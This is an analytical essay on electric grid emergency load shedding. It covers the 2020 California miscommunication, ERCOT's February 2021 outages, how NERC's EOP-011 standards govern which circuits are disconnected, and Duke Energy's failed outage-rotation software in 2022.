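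Some customers lost power anyway because of a misunderstanding. The Northern California Power Agency (NCPA) supplies electricity to a group of mostly city-owned utilities and relays CAISO's instructions to them. According to NCPA (2022), CAISO called the agency's dispatch center at 5:53 p.m., and the dispatcher understood the call as a request to shed 46.02 megawatts. The dispatcher had Alameda, Lodi, Santa Clara, Palo Alto, Healdsburg and Ukiah turn off power to some customers, and learned of the misunderstanding only after calling CAISO to report that the load had been shed. The agency began restoring power immediately, and the longest outage lasted about an hour.

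CAISO's chief executive, Elliot Mainzer, said that utilities had been told to prepare for outages but had received no order to start them (DRG News, 2022). He attributed the outages to "confusion and misunderstanding" (San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Planetizen's *Disaster Averted*, 2022).

NCPA did not publish the words of the call, so it is hard to say which side was less clear. CAISO was probably telling the agency its share of the load to arm. But the figure was exact to a hundredth of a megawatt and came half an hour after an EEA 3, so someone who remembered Stage 3 could easily have taken it for an order. NCPA pointed out that EEA 3 has several phases and differs from the emergency orders of the old system.

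NERC's communication standard, COM-002-4, requires a person who receives a spoken operating instruction in an emergency to repeat it back. This catches a misheard number better than a misunderstood verb. If one person says "arm 46 megawatts" and the other repeats it, neither may notice that one of them thinks "arm" means "disconnect". Asking "Do you want customers off now?" would have exposed the difference, but the dispatcher did not call back until after the outages had begun.

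The agency's general manager, Randy Howard, argued that the outages, while inadvertent, had helped keep the grid stable. They could have helped only slightly, because 46 megawatts was less than a thousandth of the day's peak demand. CAISO's operators had judged that they could wait, but the dispatcher, trying to carry out their decision, cut off customers they had chosen to keep supplied. In *Emergency notifications* (2023), a fact sheet from the following summer, CAISO described the order to begin outages as "the final step" of an EEA 3.

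## The Texas load shed of February 2021

Early on Monday 15 February 2021, ERCOT's operators began disconnecting customers to preserve reserves, as CAISO had done in August 2020, when frequency stayed close to normal. Half an hour later, they were disconnecting customers to keep the Texas grid from collapsing. The outages they ordered lasted nearly three days and reached 20,000 megawatts, twenty times CAISO's larger order. Two sources describe the events almost minute by minute: FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), and Magness (2021), *Review of February 2021 Extreme Cold Weather Event*, the slides that ERCOT's chief executive showed its board on 24 February.

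### The hour before the first order

On Sunday evening demand reached 69,871 megawatts, a winter record for ERCOT. At about 10 p.m. an arctic front began to disable power plants quickly. Over the next three hours, plants failed or cut output, removing about 6,000 megawatts, more than half of it because equipment froze. Texas has its own interconnection, and its links to other grids could bring in at most 1,220 megawatts.

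At 12:15 a.m. ERCOT declared EEA 1 because the reserves that respond automatically to falling frequency had dropped below 2,300 megawatts. ERCOT had chosen that threshold in 1988 to cover the simultaneous loss of a nuclear unit and the next largest unit. It called on customers who had agreed to cut their use, for a total of 847 megawatts, but it had lost another 473 megawatts of generation in the previous ten minutes.

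ERCOT declared EEA 2 at 1:07 and four minutes later disconnected some large users who had sold it the right to do so. Frequency recovered to the normal range, above 59.95 hertz. Relays would have disconnected those same users automatically at 59.7 hertz, and ERCOT had been counting them as reserve. Disconnecting them used up some of that protection, and within five minutes the reserve from this source fell from 907 megawatts to 391.

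At 1:18 a unit producing 133 megawatts tripped, and frequency fell by 0.03 hertz. The unit was supplying about 0.2 percent of demand, but the other generators had almost no spare output to replace it. Reserves were now below 1,430 megawatts, ERCOT's threshold for EEA 3 at the time.

### Five orders in forty minutes

ERCOT declared EEA 3 at 1:20 and gave its first order to shed firm load. Four more followed:

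| Time | Frequency | Recorded reserves | Order | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 Hz | 1,377 MW (at 1:18) | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 Hz | 1,267 MW | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 Hz | 1,435 MW | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 Hz | 1,403 MW | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 a.m. | Above 59.69 Hz and rising | 1,556 MW (at 1:57) | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW |

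The first order seemed to work, and frequency was back at 60 hertz by 1:26. From 1:35 to 1:44, the grid lost more than 1,500 megawatts of generation as units failed or reduced output, and it lost another 1,712 megawatts in the next five minutes. At 1:51 frequency fell below 59.4 hertz.

ERCOT let power plants disconnect automatically if frequency stayed at or below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes. FERC and NERC estimated that about 17,000 megawatts of generation, more than a quarter of what was still running, would have tripped if that had happened. Automatic underfrequency load shedding would have responded, but ERCOT required it to cover only 25 percent of load, or about 15,400 megawatts at that moment, slightly less than the estimated generation loss.

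Frequency reached its lowest point at 1:54, which FERC and NERC give as 59.304 hertz and Magness as 59.302. The first block of automatic load shedding was set to act at 59.3. For those few minutes, frequency was therefore low enough to keep the plants' nine-minute timers running but not low enough to trigger the main automatic load shedding. A slightly deeper fall would have made relays cut about 3,000 megawatts. A few relays did disconnect 276 megawatts, presumably because frequency was so close to their setting, but the recovery otherwise depended on the operators' orders.

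Frequency rose above 59.4 hertz at 1:55, after four minutes and 23 seconds below that level, with a little over four and a half minutes left on the timers. ERCOT had already given three orders to shed load by the time frequency crossed 59.4, although Utility Dive reported that ERCOT spent this period at low frequency "before it began to shed load".

### When to order and how much

ERCOT's threshold largely determined the timing of the first order but not its size. Reserves were a poor guide to the later orders. The recorded figure was slightly higher at 1:55, when the grid was minutes from a possible collapse, than at 1:18, when frequency was nearly normal. ERCOT later found that some of the companies that schedule power plants had been slow to update their reserve figures that week.

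The operators also had to act before they could see the effect of their last order. When they ordered 3,000 megawatts of load shed at 1:50, demand was 61,469 megawatts. At 1:55 it was 61,583. They could not tell whether the utilities were still carrying out the order or it was too small, so they ordered another 3,500 megawatts shed. The reductions then took effect together. By 2:09 demand had fallen to 54,775 megawatts and frequency had overshot to 60.094 hertz. A large enough overshoot can trip generators, but this one was mild. By 2:30 ERCOT had ordered 1,500 megawatts restored.

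FERC and NERC concluded that ERCOT's operators implemented their emergency measures correctly, but that the early blocks of load shed were too small to keep up with the plant failures. Plants had been failing at about 2,000 megawatts an hour since 10 p.m., so an order to shed 1,000 megawatts would offset about half an hour of failures if the trend held. ERCOT issued the second order 25 minutes after the first.

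With hindsight, a larger first order looks better than waiting. ERCOT had to disconnect the additional customers, and many more, within the hour, and the delay brought the whole grid close to failure. The case for waiting was that frequency had recovered, recorded reserves had climbed to almost 1,700 megawatts by 1:35, and a larger order would have cut power to more people based on a forecast, on a night when Dallas fell to 4 degrees Fahrenheit.

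### When to stop

Generators kept failing through Monday, and by about 7 p.m. ERCOT had 20,000 megawatts of load shed orders in force. The help it received from outside depended on operators at other grids. At 4:17 that morning, MISO had grounds to curtail power crossing its overloaded lines, which would have reduced imports to both ERCOT and SPP. MISO's operators knew about both emergencies and held off until 7:30, while PJM shut down some wind generation to relieve the lines. At 12:04 p.m., SPP disconnected 610 megawatts of its own customers' load and also cut its exports to Texas by about 250 megawatts for up to two hours.

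On Tuesday, as many Texas generators failed as returned to service, so ERCOT eased its load-shed orders during the day and raised them again for the evening peak. Milder weather on Wednesday let it reduce them steadily.

Operators still had to judge whether an improvement would last. ERCOT (2021) told a committee of the Texas House that on Wednesday its staff reviewed demand forecasts for the Thursday and Friday morning peaks and assessed the risks of residential and industrial demand returning. They discussed whether lower market prices might lead some generators to go offline as demand rose. They also wanted large industrial users to return slowly, because a sudden jump in demand could have unbalanced the system again.

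At 11:55 p.m. on Wednesday, after about 70 hours of load shedding, ERCOT told utilities to restore all the remaining load. It stayed at EEA 3 until 9 a.m. on Friday, through both morning peaks it had been worried about. Some customers remained without power after the orders ended because ice had damaged lines or crews had to restore circuits by hand.

### How ERCOT divides an order

ERCOT does not control the supply to any neighborhood. Its operators choose a total, and fixed percentages divide it among the transmission operators. Magness listed seventeen of them, including these:

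| Transmission operator | Share | Of the first 1,000 MW | Of 20,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncor | 36.01% | 360 MW | 7,202 MW |
| CenterPoint Energy Houston | 24.83% | 248 MW | 4,966 MW |
| AEP Texas Central | 8.70% | 87 MW | 1,740 MW |
| CPS Energy (San Antonio) | 6.79% | 68 MW | 1,358 MW |
| Austin Energy | 3.71% | 37 MW | 742 MW |
| Lamar County Electric Cooperative | 0.07% | 0.7 MW | 14 MW |

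With fixed shares, no one has to negotiate at 1:50 in the morning over how much load each utility sheds, but the shares don't account for conditions that night. A city whose hospitals and water plants are spread over most of its circuits has to shed the same proportion as a city where they are on only a few. The Texas Utilities Code, in *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding*, now requires shares that vary by season with each utility's past peak demand.

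ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026) require transmission operators to make sure that ERCOT's instructions "are carried out as issued". In 2021, the companies that own and run the local lines chose which circuits to disconnect. Their staff disconnected some circuits remotely from a control room and sent crews to disconnect others, which took much longer. Each company tended to shed a little more load than its share to be sure of meeting it, so the total usually exceeded ERCOT's order.

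### Why the outages stopped rotating

ERCOT called these "rotating outages", and for many customers they did not rotate. The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a utility must shed S megawatts and has circuits carrying P megawatts that it may use for rotation. It can divide those circuits into P/S groups and switch off one group at a time, for a period t. Each circuit is then off for a share S/P of the time, and its turn comes round every

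t · P / S

Suppose the circuits available for rotation carry 1,000 megawatts (P), the utility must shed 250 megawatts (S), and each outage lasts 30 minutes (t). The circuits form four groups, and each group loses power for half an hour in every two hours. If S rises to 500, each group loses power for half an hour in every hour. At 800, customers get seven and a half minutes of power between half-hour outages. When S reaches P, every available circuit stays off and the outages can no longer rotate. Beyond that, the utility must either cut circuits it meant to protect or shed less than it was ordered to.

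In Texas, S was very large and P was small. Utilities had to keep at least 25 percent of load on circuits with automatic underfrequency relays, and they also protected circuits serving hospitals, police stations, water plants and other critical customers. Protecting a hospital generally means protecting every house on the same circuit. ERCOT estimated that demand would have peaked at 76,819 megawatts without the outages, so an order to shed 20,000 megawatts covered about 26 percent of it. With another 25 percent reserved for the relays, 49 percent remained. If critical circuits carried that much of a utility's load, the utility could not rotate outages at all. This calculation is rough because the proportions differed among utilities, but it shows that a utility could run out of circuits without having an extraordinary number of critical customers.

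Austin Energy ran out of circuits it could shut off because every circuit still on was serving something critical. Its general manager said, "There is no more energy we can shut off at this time." Homes on the critical circuits kept their power while others were off for days, and researchers have since studied which communities had the longest outages.

Manual load shedding also raised the share of the remaining load on circuits with underfrequency relays. For example, if a utility has 1,000 megawatts of load, 300 of it on relay circuits, and disconnects 300 megawatts of other load, the relay circuits carry 43 percent of what remains, far above the required 25 percent. The utility could include 125 megawatts of the relay circuits in its rotating outages and still comply, but only if its staff could measure the margin as it changed. One transmission operator told FERC and NERC that at times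 more than 60 percent of its load was on relay circuits, which kept it from rotating outages among much of the rest.

Several times ERCOT's operators advised utilities to disconnect relay circuits by hand to meet their shares of the load shed. The operators chose the second block, which relays disconnect automatically if frequency falls to 58.9 hertz. FERC and NERC accepted that disconnecting relay circuits by hand can be the less harmful choice, but recommended starting with the last block, set at 58.5 hertz, because the grid is least likely to need it. The emergency standard then in force did not say when an operator may disconnect these circuits by hand.

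Nobody had planned for outages on this scale. ERCOT had last ordered large cold-weather outages in February 2011, when it requested at most 4,000 megawatts over a period of seven and a half hours. Magness told the board that utilities could cycle customers on and off then, but in 2021 had to leave some off for days to keep essential services running (S&P Global, 2021). Under the formula, a utility whose turn came every two and a half hours at the 2011 level could not have rotated outages at all at five times that level. ERCOT had also canceled its load shed drills for the winter of 2020 because of the pandemic, though a drill based on the 2011 outages would probably not have exposed the problem.

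### Cutting power to the gas supply

Many Texas power plants burn natural gas, and much of the equipment that produces and processes gas runs on electricity. When utilities disconnected circuits, they cut power to some of the wells and processing plants that supplied the generators ERCOT needed. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on any list of customers protected from these outages.

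To get on such a list, a gas company had to notify its electric utility. A state form for this said it was not for "field services", a term producers usually apply to themselves, which may have discouraged them from using it. At least one producer had instead enrolled facilities in a program that paid it to be disconnected in an emergency.

No single control room had all the relevant information. ERCOT could see that generators were short of gas, but it did not choose which circuits to disconnect and did not expect load shedding to make the shortage worse. The utilities chose the circuits, often without knowing which ones fed gas wells or which power plants burned the gas from those wells. In SPP's area, two transmission operators contacted gas companies during the emergency and either left the companies' circuits on or confirmed that the sites had their own generators.

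Load shedding worsened a gas shortage that had begun without it. Nobody has measured by how much, but it was probably a secondary cause. Freezing weather accounted for 58 percent of the fall in gas production from 8 to 20 February across Texas and neighboring states, including wells that companies shut to protect them from the cold. Loss of electricity accounted for 23.5 percent, but FERC and NERC could not separate load shedding from power lines brought down by ice. Of the gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel, 60 percent had already had it by 14 February, before ERCOT shed any load. At gas processing plants, the share of lost output due to power cuts rose from 15 percent on 14 February to 21 percent on 17 February.

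### The deaths

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. FERC and NERC report at least 210 deaths and connect most of them to the outages. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and illnesses that the cold made worse. FERC and NERC took the death count from a July 2021 Houston Public Media report and don't explain how the cases were collected or tied to a loss of power.

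A count of this kind includes only deaths that a doctor, medical examiner or reporter has linked to the storm, so it is likely to be low. A heart attack in an unheated house can look like any other heart attack on a death certificate. The usual alternative is to compare all deaths in the period with the number expected from earlier years. That method includes the deaths the count misses, but it has a wide margin of error and cannot distinguish deaths caused by the loss of power from deaths caused by the cold. Neither method distinguishes deaths due to the outages ERCOT ordered from deaths due to outages that began when ice brought down local lines.

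These deaths are also weak evidence that ERCOT should have shed less load, since the likely alternative at 1:50 a.m. was a blackout of the whole Texas grid in the same cold. They are more relevant to the failure to rotate outages. A house can stay habitable through a half-hour outage, but it may not be after two days without heat in freezing weather, and people begin burning whatever they have to keep warm indoors.

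## Choosing which circuits to disconnect

An order to shed load specifies a number of megawatts, and someone has to choose which circuits to disconnect. When Texas utilities ran out of circuits to rotate in February 2021, the emergency standard in force had one provision about this choice, which required planners to minimize the overlap between manual and automatic load shedding. EOP-011-4 has nine provisions relevant to this choice, but none specifies a type of customer whose power must always stay on.

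### How the wording changed

*Reliability Standard EOP-003-2*, which NERC's board adopted in 2010, required operators who had tried everything else to shed load "rather than risk an uncontrolled failure". Operators had to have plans for shedding load manually and be able to carry them out in time. The standard did not specify which circuits to disconnect, so a utility could have planned to manually disconnect the same circuits that its underfrequency relays would open. The relays would then have had nothing left to disconnect in a sudden failure.

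NERC merged that standard into EOP-011-1, partly to "eliminate ambiguity", according to its *Technical Justification EOP-011-1 Emergency Operations and Planning* (2014). A draft from that summer would have required manual load shedding to be "coordinated to minimize the use of automatic Load shedding". Read literally, this meant operators should shed load early enough that the relays never act. DTE Electric, a Michigan utility, objected that the intent was to keep the circuits used for manual shedding separate from those used for automatic shedding, and proposed "minimize the overlap" instead. The drafting team, the industry specialists who write a standard's text, adopted the idea, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* on the 2014 draft.

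After the Texas outages, FERC and NERC's inquiry went further, recommending that utilities separate manual circuits from relay circuits and from those serving critical loads. It also recommended disconnecting relay circuits manually only as a last resort. The drafting team for version 3 put three wordings to a vote in March 2022, according to NERC's *Project 2021-07 Extreme Cold Weather Grid Operations, Preparedness, and Coordination* (2022). The winning wording kept the phrase "minimize the overlap". The team explained in NERC's *Extreme Cold Weather Preparedness Technical Rationale and Justification for EOP-011-3* (2022) that complete separation is "not always practical or warranted". It also let utilities choose the method, such as keeping separate lists of circuits or setting control software to block certain switches.

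Version 4 added critical natural gas loads and extended the duties to the companies that run local wires. The compliance dates below are for Texas RE and come from *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026). It does not list R7 separately, so the table shows the standard's general effective date for R7.

| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires | What the company still decides | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
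| 1.2.5.1 | Transmission operator | Manual load shedding fast enough for the emergency | How fast that is | 1 Oct 2024 |
| 1.2.5.2 | Transmission operator | Minimal overlap between circuits for shedding and circuits serving critical loads | Which loads are critical, and how much overlap is unavoidable | 1 Oct 2024 for manual shedding, 1 Apr 2027 for relays |
| 1.2.5.3 | Transmission operator | Minimal overlap between manual circuits and relay circuits | How much overlap is unavoidable | 1 Oct 2024 |
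| 1.2.5.4 | Transmission operator | Relay circuits disconnected by hand only where system conditions warrant it | Which conditions, and which relay circuits go first | 1 Oct 2024 |
| 1.2.5.5 | Transmission operator | Identifying and prioritizing critical gas loads | Which facilities count, and how they rank | 1 Apr 2027 |
| 2.2.8 | Balancing authority | Keeping critical gas loads out of demand response in extreme cold | Which facilities count, and what "extreme cold" is | 1 Apr 2027 |
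| 2.2.9 | Balancing authority | Provisions for transmission operators to shed load in line with Part 1.2.5 | How to pass on and divide an order | 1 Oct 2024 for manual shedding, 1 Apr 2027 for relays |
| R7 | Transmission operator | Identifying and notifying, every year, the companies that must help shed load | Whose help it needs | 1 Oct 2024 |
| R8 | Notified distribution providers and transmission owners | A load shedding plan covering the same five points as Part 1.2.5 | The same choices, for their own circuits | 1 Apr 2027 |

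Part 1.2.5.2 is narrower in version 4 than in version 3. Version 3 referred to "designated critical loads", which the drafting team took to include loads that matter to public health or the welfare of the community. Version 4 adds that the loads must be "essential to the reliability of the BES", which a hospital is not, because the high-voltage grid can run without it. The team added the phrase to stop companies from listing gas facilities that have no effect on the grid, but in this part it applies to all critical loads.

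Utilities protect hospitals anyway, under state rules or their own policies. The Texas utility commission's non-mandatory *Critical Natural Gas Guidance* calls for each utility to define and rank its own classes of critical load, with public safety as a guiding consideration. Austin Energy had two such classes before the 2021 storm and gave the first priority, according to the American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding*. The utility expected to rotate its non-critical circuits, turning each off for 10 minutes and on for 15. That schedule works only while the utility is ordered to shed no more than 40 percent of the load on those circuits.

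### A worked example

Suppose a utility serves 4,000 megawatts of load. Circuits carrying 1,000 megawatts have underfrequency relays, and separate circuits carrying 1,400 megawatts serve critical customers. That leaves circuits carrying 1,600 megawatts for rotating outages. An order to shed 400 megawatts would keep each of those circuits off a quarter of the time, while an order to shed 1,600 would keep all of them off until the order ended.

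The utility could also include the relay circuits in the rotation, which would enlarge the pool to 2,600 megawatts. Customers on the ordinary circuits would have shorter outages, but customers on the relay circuits would lose power too, and the automatic backstop would be weaker. The table assumes all circuits in the pool take equal turns.

| Order | Time each circuit is off, relay circuits spared | Relay circuits' share of remaining load | Time each circuit is off, relay circuits included | Relay circuits' share of remaining load |
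|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 25% | 28% | 15% | 24% |
| 800 MW | 50% | 31% | 31% | 22% |
| 1,600 MW | 100% | 42% | 62% | 16% |

Before the emergency, relay circuits carried 25 percent of the load. If operators spare these circuits, their share of the remaining load rises as operators disconnect more of the others. Each block of relays then disconnects a larger fraction of that load, so frequency may overshoot and trip generators. Tacoma Power, a utility in Washington state, made this argument in a response printed in NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023). The risk is limited because relays act in stages, and later stages don't operate if frequency recovers.

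Tacoma Power asked NERC to let utilities take a proportional share of each order from relay circuits. In the example, the order to disconnect 1,600 megawatts covers 40 percent of the load, so the utility would keep 400 of its 1,000 megawatts of relay circuits off at any time. The other 600 would be 25 percent of the 2,400 megawatts still running, the same share as before the order. The remaining 1,200 megawatts would come from ordinary circuits, which would be off 75 percent of the time instead of continuously, while relay circuits would be off 40 percent of the time instead of never. In this case the proportional method is clearly better than sparing the relay circuits, provided the utility can measure the load on them.

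At Tacoma Power, the share of load on relays ranges from 24 percent in June to 42 percent in February, and it also varies with the time of day. The utility acknowledged that real-time monitoring could take some companies significant effort. The drafting team kept its wording but replied that it did not intend compliance to prevent utilities from managing load shedding for reliability. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2022) had already noted that members may have the option of using some of this relay "margin" for rotating outages.

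The example also assumes that no circuit is both critical and on a relay. If circuits carrying 300 megawatts were both, the utility would have 1,900 megawatts to rotate, not 1,600. From April 2027, Part 1.2.5.2 will require plans to minimize that overlap as well. A utility that moves those relays to ordinary circuits better protects its critical customers from a sudden frequency drop, but it has 300 fewer megawatts to rotate.

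### When conditions warrant using relay circuits

The version 3 rationale describes three situations in which an operator may need to disconnect relay circuits by hand. In the first, the operator has no ordinary circuits left to disconnect. The drafting team called disconnecting relay circuits the "lesser evil" in this situation and, like the inquiry, recommended starting with those set to trip at the lowest frequency.

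In the second case, the utility uses relay circuits before it runs out of others, to improve the rotation and keep the relay share in balance. This proportional method goes beyond the inquiry's "last resort". The third case is a local emergency. To relieve one overloaded line, as around New Orleans in May 2025, an operator has to disconnect load where it will reduce the flow on that line, and every circuit that would help may have a relay or serve a critical customer.

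The team advised companies to write the qualifying conditions into their plans. A plan could allow the use of relay circuits once an order exceeds half of the ordinary pool, and specify the minimum relay share to preserve. That would settle much of the question before the emergency. But the advice is not enforceable, and a plan that merely repeats "where warranted by system conditions" leaves the whole decision to the operator.

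### Circuits that serve mixed customers

The figures in the example look more exact than a real utility's would, because utilities switch whole circuits rather than individual customers. A feeder, the line that carries power from a substation into a neighborhood, may supply a hospital, a supermarket and two thousand homes. If the utility leaves the feeder on for the hospital, the supermarket and the homes keep their power too.

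Suppose critical customers use only 300 of the 1,400 megawatts on critical circuits, and the other 1,100 go to ordinary customers nearby. If the utility installed switches that let it disconnect half of that ordinary load separately, the pool would grow from 1,600 to 2,150 megawatts. If the operator were then ordered to disconnect 1,600 megawatts, customers in the pool would have power about a quarter of the time instead of not at all. Installing the switches takes money and time, so it can't help an operator who already has an order to carry out.

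The opposite mistake also happens, because a utility may not know that a small gas facility at the end of a rural feeder is critical. The load on each feeder changes through the day and the year, so disconnecting a list of circuits that totals 400 megawatts in one season may shed much less in another. MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability* reports that many utilities in its region, which covers the north-central United States and parts of Canada, have control software that shows the current megawatts on each listed circuit. This corrects the totals, but it doesn't distinguish a hospital's load from that of the homes on the same circuit.

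### Which gas facilities count

Because Texas utilities had cut power to part of the gas supply, the inquiry recommended protecting critical gas facilities from both manual and automatic load shedding. In version 4, the drafting team instead required companies to "prioritize" them. NERC's *Extreme Cold Weather Preparedness Technical Rationale and Justification for EOP-011-4* (2023) says it was not reasonable to expect companies to protect all of these facilities, because in a severe enough emergency an operator may have to disconnect some of them to save the system.

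The rationale suggests giving compressors on pipelines that feed power plants higher priority for protection than wells. Most companies should exclude the few most critical facilities from load shedding and disconnect the others only when a load-shedding order is large. They can move a gas facility on a relay circuit to a stage that trips at a lower frequency or after a longer delay.

Ranking is better than blanket protection because every protected circuit makes outages longer for other customers. If the utility in the example moved 300 megawatts of circuits with gas facilities from its ordinary pool to its critical group, an order for 400 megawatts would keep the remaining circuits off 31 percent of the time instead of 25. That increase is worth accepting to keep a power plant supplied, but not to protect a facility that feeds no power plant.

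Some official descriptions are stricter than the standard's text. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP–011–4 and TOP–002–5* calls it essential to "protect" gas facilities that serve power plants. Camacho's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance*, written for Texas RE, describes the aim as excluding critical gas loads from emergency load shedding programs in extreme cold. A utility that disconnected a low-ranked gas facility late in a severe emergency would be following the drafting team's rationale, but it might still have to defend the decision to an auditor who expected the facility to be excluded.

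The standard does not define a critical gas load. In the 2023 comments, MISO asked for at least a minimum definition, and Tacoma Power warned that every company and auditor would otherwise have its own. Others, including a forum of power plant owners, supported leaving the definition to the companies because the equipment that matters can change over time. The drafting team decided that a definition might be too broad to be useful and added the words "as defined by the Applicable Entity". NERC recorded that NRG, a power plant owner, agreed "as long as this approach is remembered down the road".

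The strongest objection came from American Electric Power (AEP), a large utility, which pointed out that a transmission operator can study how losing a line affects the grid but has no tools for studying how losing a compressor affects the gas supply. A gas company has the opposite problem. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the Northwest's transmission, added that gas companies have no duty to cooperate and closely guard such information. The drafting team suggested sending gas companies criteria and asking them to identify their own critical sites, relying on local rules that require this, or using existing records. It also warned that any part of the gas system may become critical during a severe storm. A list made in the autumn is therefore only a starting point, and operators need to keep talking to gas companies as conditions change.

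The Tennessee Valley Authority also noticed that five kinds of company must identify critical gas loads, but nothing requires them to agree. The wording the team added specifies who decides, but not how to resolve disagreements. For example, a balancing authority could treat a compressor as critical and bar it from demand response, while the local utility leaves the compressor on an ordinary circuit it plans to shed.

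Part 2.2.8 covers programs that pay gas companies to have their power disconnected, as at least one Texas producer had agreed to do. An early draft barred critical gas loads from these programs whenever disconnecting them would harm the grid. The final text applies only in extreme cold, because NERC had limited the project to cold weather. In a heat wave, when gas-fired plants may be running at full output, a balancing authority can still call on a critical compressor to shut down. The drafting team noted that companies may set stricter rules for themselves.

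### Local utilities and the 30-month wait

A balancing authority has neither the control nor the visibility to design a circuit list, as the drafting team acknowledged in the version 3 rationale. Part 2.2.9 therefore assigns that task to the transmission operators, many of whom depend on local utilities to open the breakers. R7 requires the transmission operator to tell those utilities each year that it needs their help, and R8 requires each utility it notifies to write its own load shedding plan.

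These local plans contain the choices closest to the customer, but the transmission operator does not have to approve them. Texas RE proposed requiring approval, and the drafting team replied that a transmission operator is not in a position to approve a plan it receives. That is partly fair, since the local utility knows its own feeders best, but a transmission operator could at least check whether several local plans together would shed enough load in time.

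The notified companies have until 1 April 2027 to comply, which is 30 months after the standard's effective date and more than six years after the Texas outages. Bonneville considered 30 months too short, because companies would first have to find the gas loads and then design and install relays on other circuits. Texas RE saw no reason to wait that long where a company only had to update a document. The team answered that a shorter deadline for non-physical changes would make the schedule "significantly more confusing".

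Texas RE had the better argument. The final schedule already sets different dates for manual and automatic shedding within a single part, so companies could have handled one more date. An earlier deadline for identifying gas loads would have let operators avoid cutting some of these loads during manual shedding while crews were still moving relays. Companies' duties under earlier versions remain in force during the 30 months, and the team encouraged them to comply early.

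### What auditors look for

Camacho reports that NERC highlights EOP-011-4 for close monitoring in its current compliance program. Camacho recommends supporting compliance with review histories, operator logs, communication records, and internal controls such as quality checks and training.

An auditor can compare the lists and calculate how many megawatts appear on more than one. But "minimize" has no numerical threshold, so a 10 percent overlap could be a violation at a utility with plenty of spare circuits and acceptable at one with few. A utility's written reasons for its overlap are probably its best evidence of compliance.

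Tacoma Power complained that the standard requires a company to have provisions but not to show that they work. A utility could have the required lists and still find, during a February emergency, that half of its remaining load is on relays. To catch this, an auditor would need to see how the load on each list changes by hour and season, and how a large load-shedding order would change the share on relays.

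## Software that allocates and rotates outages

To rotate outages through a list of circuits, someone has to keep opening and closing breakers for as long as the shortage lasts. A large utility has too many circuits for a few people to do this quickly, so some companies use software.

The operator gives a rotation tool a target in megawatts. The tool reads the present load on each eligible circuit, selects circuits until their loads add up to the target, and sends the commands that open their breakers. After a set time, it opens the next group, closes the first, and continues through the list. If the target is 1,000 megawatts and an average circuit carries 4 megawatts, the tool must hold 250 circuits open at once. With 30-minute turns, it opens 250 circuits and closes 250 every half hour, or about 17 operations a minute.

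In cold weather, a circuit draws more power when it is restored than it did before the outage, because all its heaters start together, so the tool has to keep measuring and adjusting the total load. The operator still decides how much load to shed and when to stop. The planners who wrote the circuit list have already decided which circuits are eligible.

### Duke Energy on 24 December 2022

Duke Energy runs two balancing authorities in North and South Carolina, Duke Energy Carolinas (DEC) and Duke Energy Progress (DEP). Both shed load on the morning of Christmas Eve 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott. Four other utilities also shed load during the storm, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, which ordered cuts of about 3,200 megawatts, according to the FERC and NERC inquiry reprinted in the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Investigation of Louisville Gas and Electric Company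 and Kentucky Utilities Company*.

The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report* (2023) traces the shortage to several failures at once. The day before, Duke forecast a peak of 33,273 megawatts across the two systems, but demand would have reached an estimated 36,543. More than 5,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, and neighbors curtailed power that Duke had already bought. At 5:18 a.m. the reliability coordinator told Duke and two other utilities that no emergency energy was available, so they would have to rely on load shedding if anything else failed.

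Duke's procedure called for operators to use its Rotational Load Shed tool, which was supposed to restore each circuit after 15 to 30 minutes. The tool failed on both systems, but at different times and at different steps:

| Time (a.m.) | DEC | DEP |
|---|---|---|
| 6:14 | Control center orders 400 MW | |
| 6:25 | | Control center orders 600 MW |
| 6:27 | Tool sheds the 400 MW | |
| 6:50 | | Tool sheds the 600 MW |
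| 6:57 | | Tool stops responding while restoring load, and DEP disables it |
| 7:00–7:01 | Tool sheds two more blocks of 300 MW, for a total of 1,000 MW | |
| 7:10 | | Control center orders 200 MW more, which operators shed manually |
| 7:43 | | Control center orders 50 MW more |
| 7:52 | | Operators manually shed about 111 MW at transmission level, for a total of 961 MW |
| 7:54 | Control center orders 300 MW more, the tool fails, and DEC disables it | |

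DEP's tool could open circuits but failed when it had to close them again. Operators then worked by hand, and they cut the last 111 megawatts of load at the transmission level. A single switch there can cut off everything a substation serves, which is fast but doesn't let operators choose which of its circuits lose power.

DEC got more use than DEP out of the same software. Its tool shed another 600 megawatts just after DEP's had stopped responding, and if it kept to its interval, it had rotated the outages among customers at least twice by 7:54. DEC wanted to shed another 300 megawatts at that point but never did. The grid stayed stable anyway, probably because DEC belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, which is so large that a shortfall of 300 megawatts barely changes its frequency. ERCOT's operators could not rely on an interconnection that large in February 2021.

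DEC did not shed load manually after the tool failed, so it had no new circuits to swap for those already off. It had to leave the same customers without power to keep 1,000 megawatts off. DEC ordered the load restored at 10 a.m., and FERC and NERC report that its staff closed the last of these circuits at 3:45 p.m. The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff found that about 5 percent of affected customers across the two systems still had no power after 4 p.m., and that the last got it back at 7:34 the next morning.

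Utility Dive reported that about 500,000 customers lost power, roughly 15 percent of Duke's total in the two states. In South Carolina the average outage was just under three hours, and some lasted more than ten. The tool was to blame for only part of that time, because rotation during a shortage spreads the outage among more people without reducing the total. After the order ended, Duke had enough power, and customers were waiting only for someone to reconnect them.

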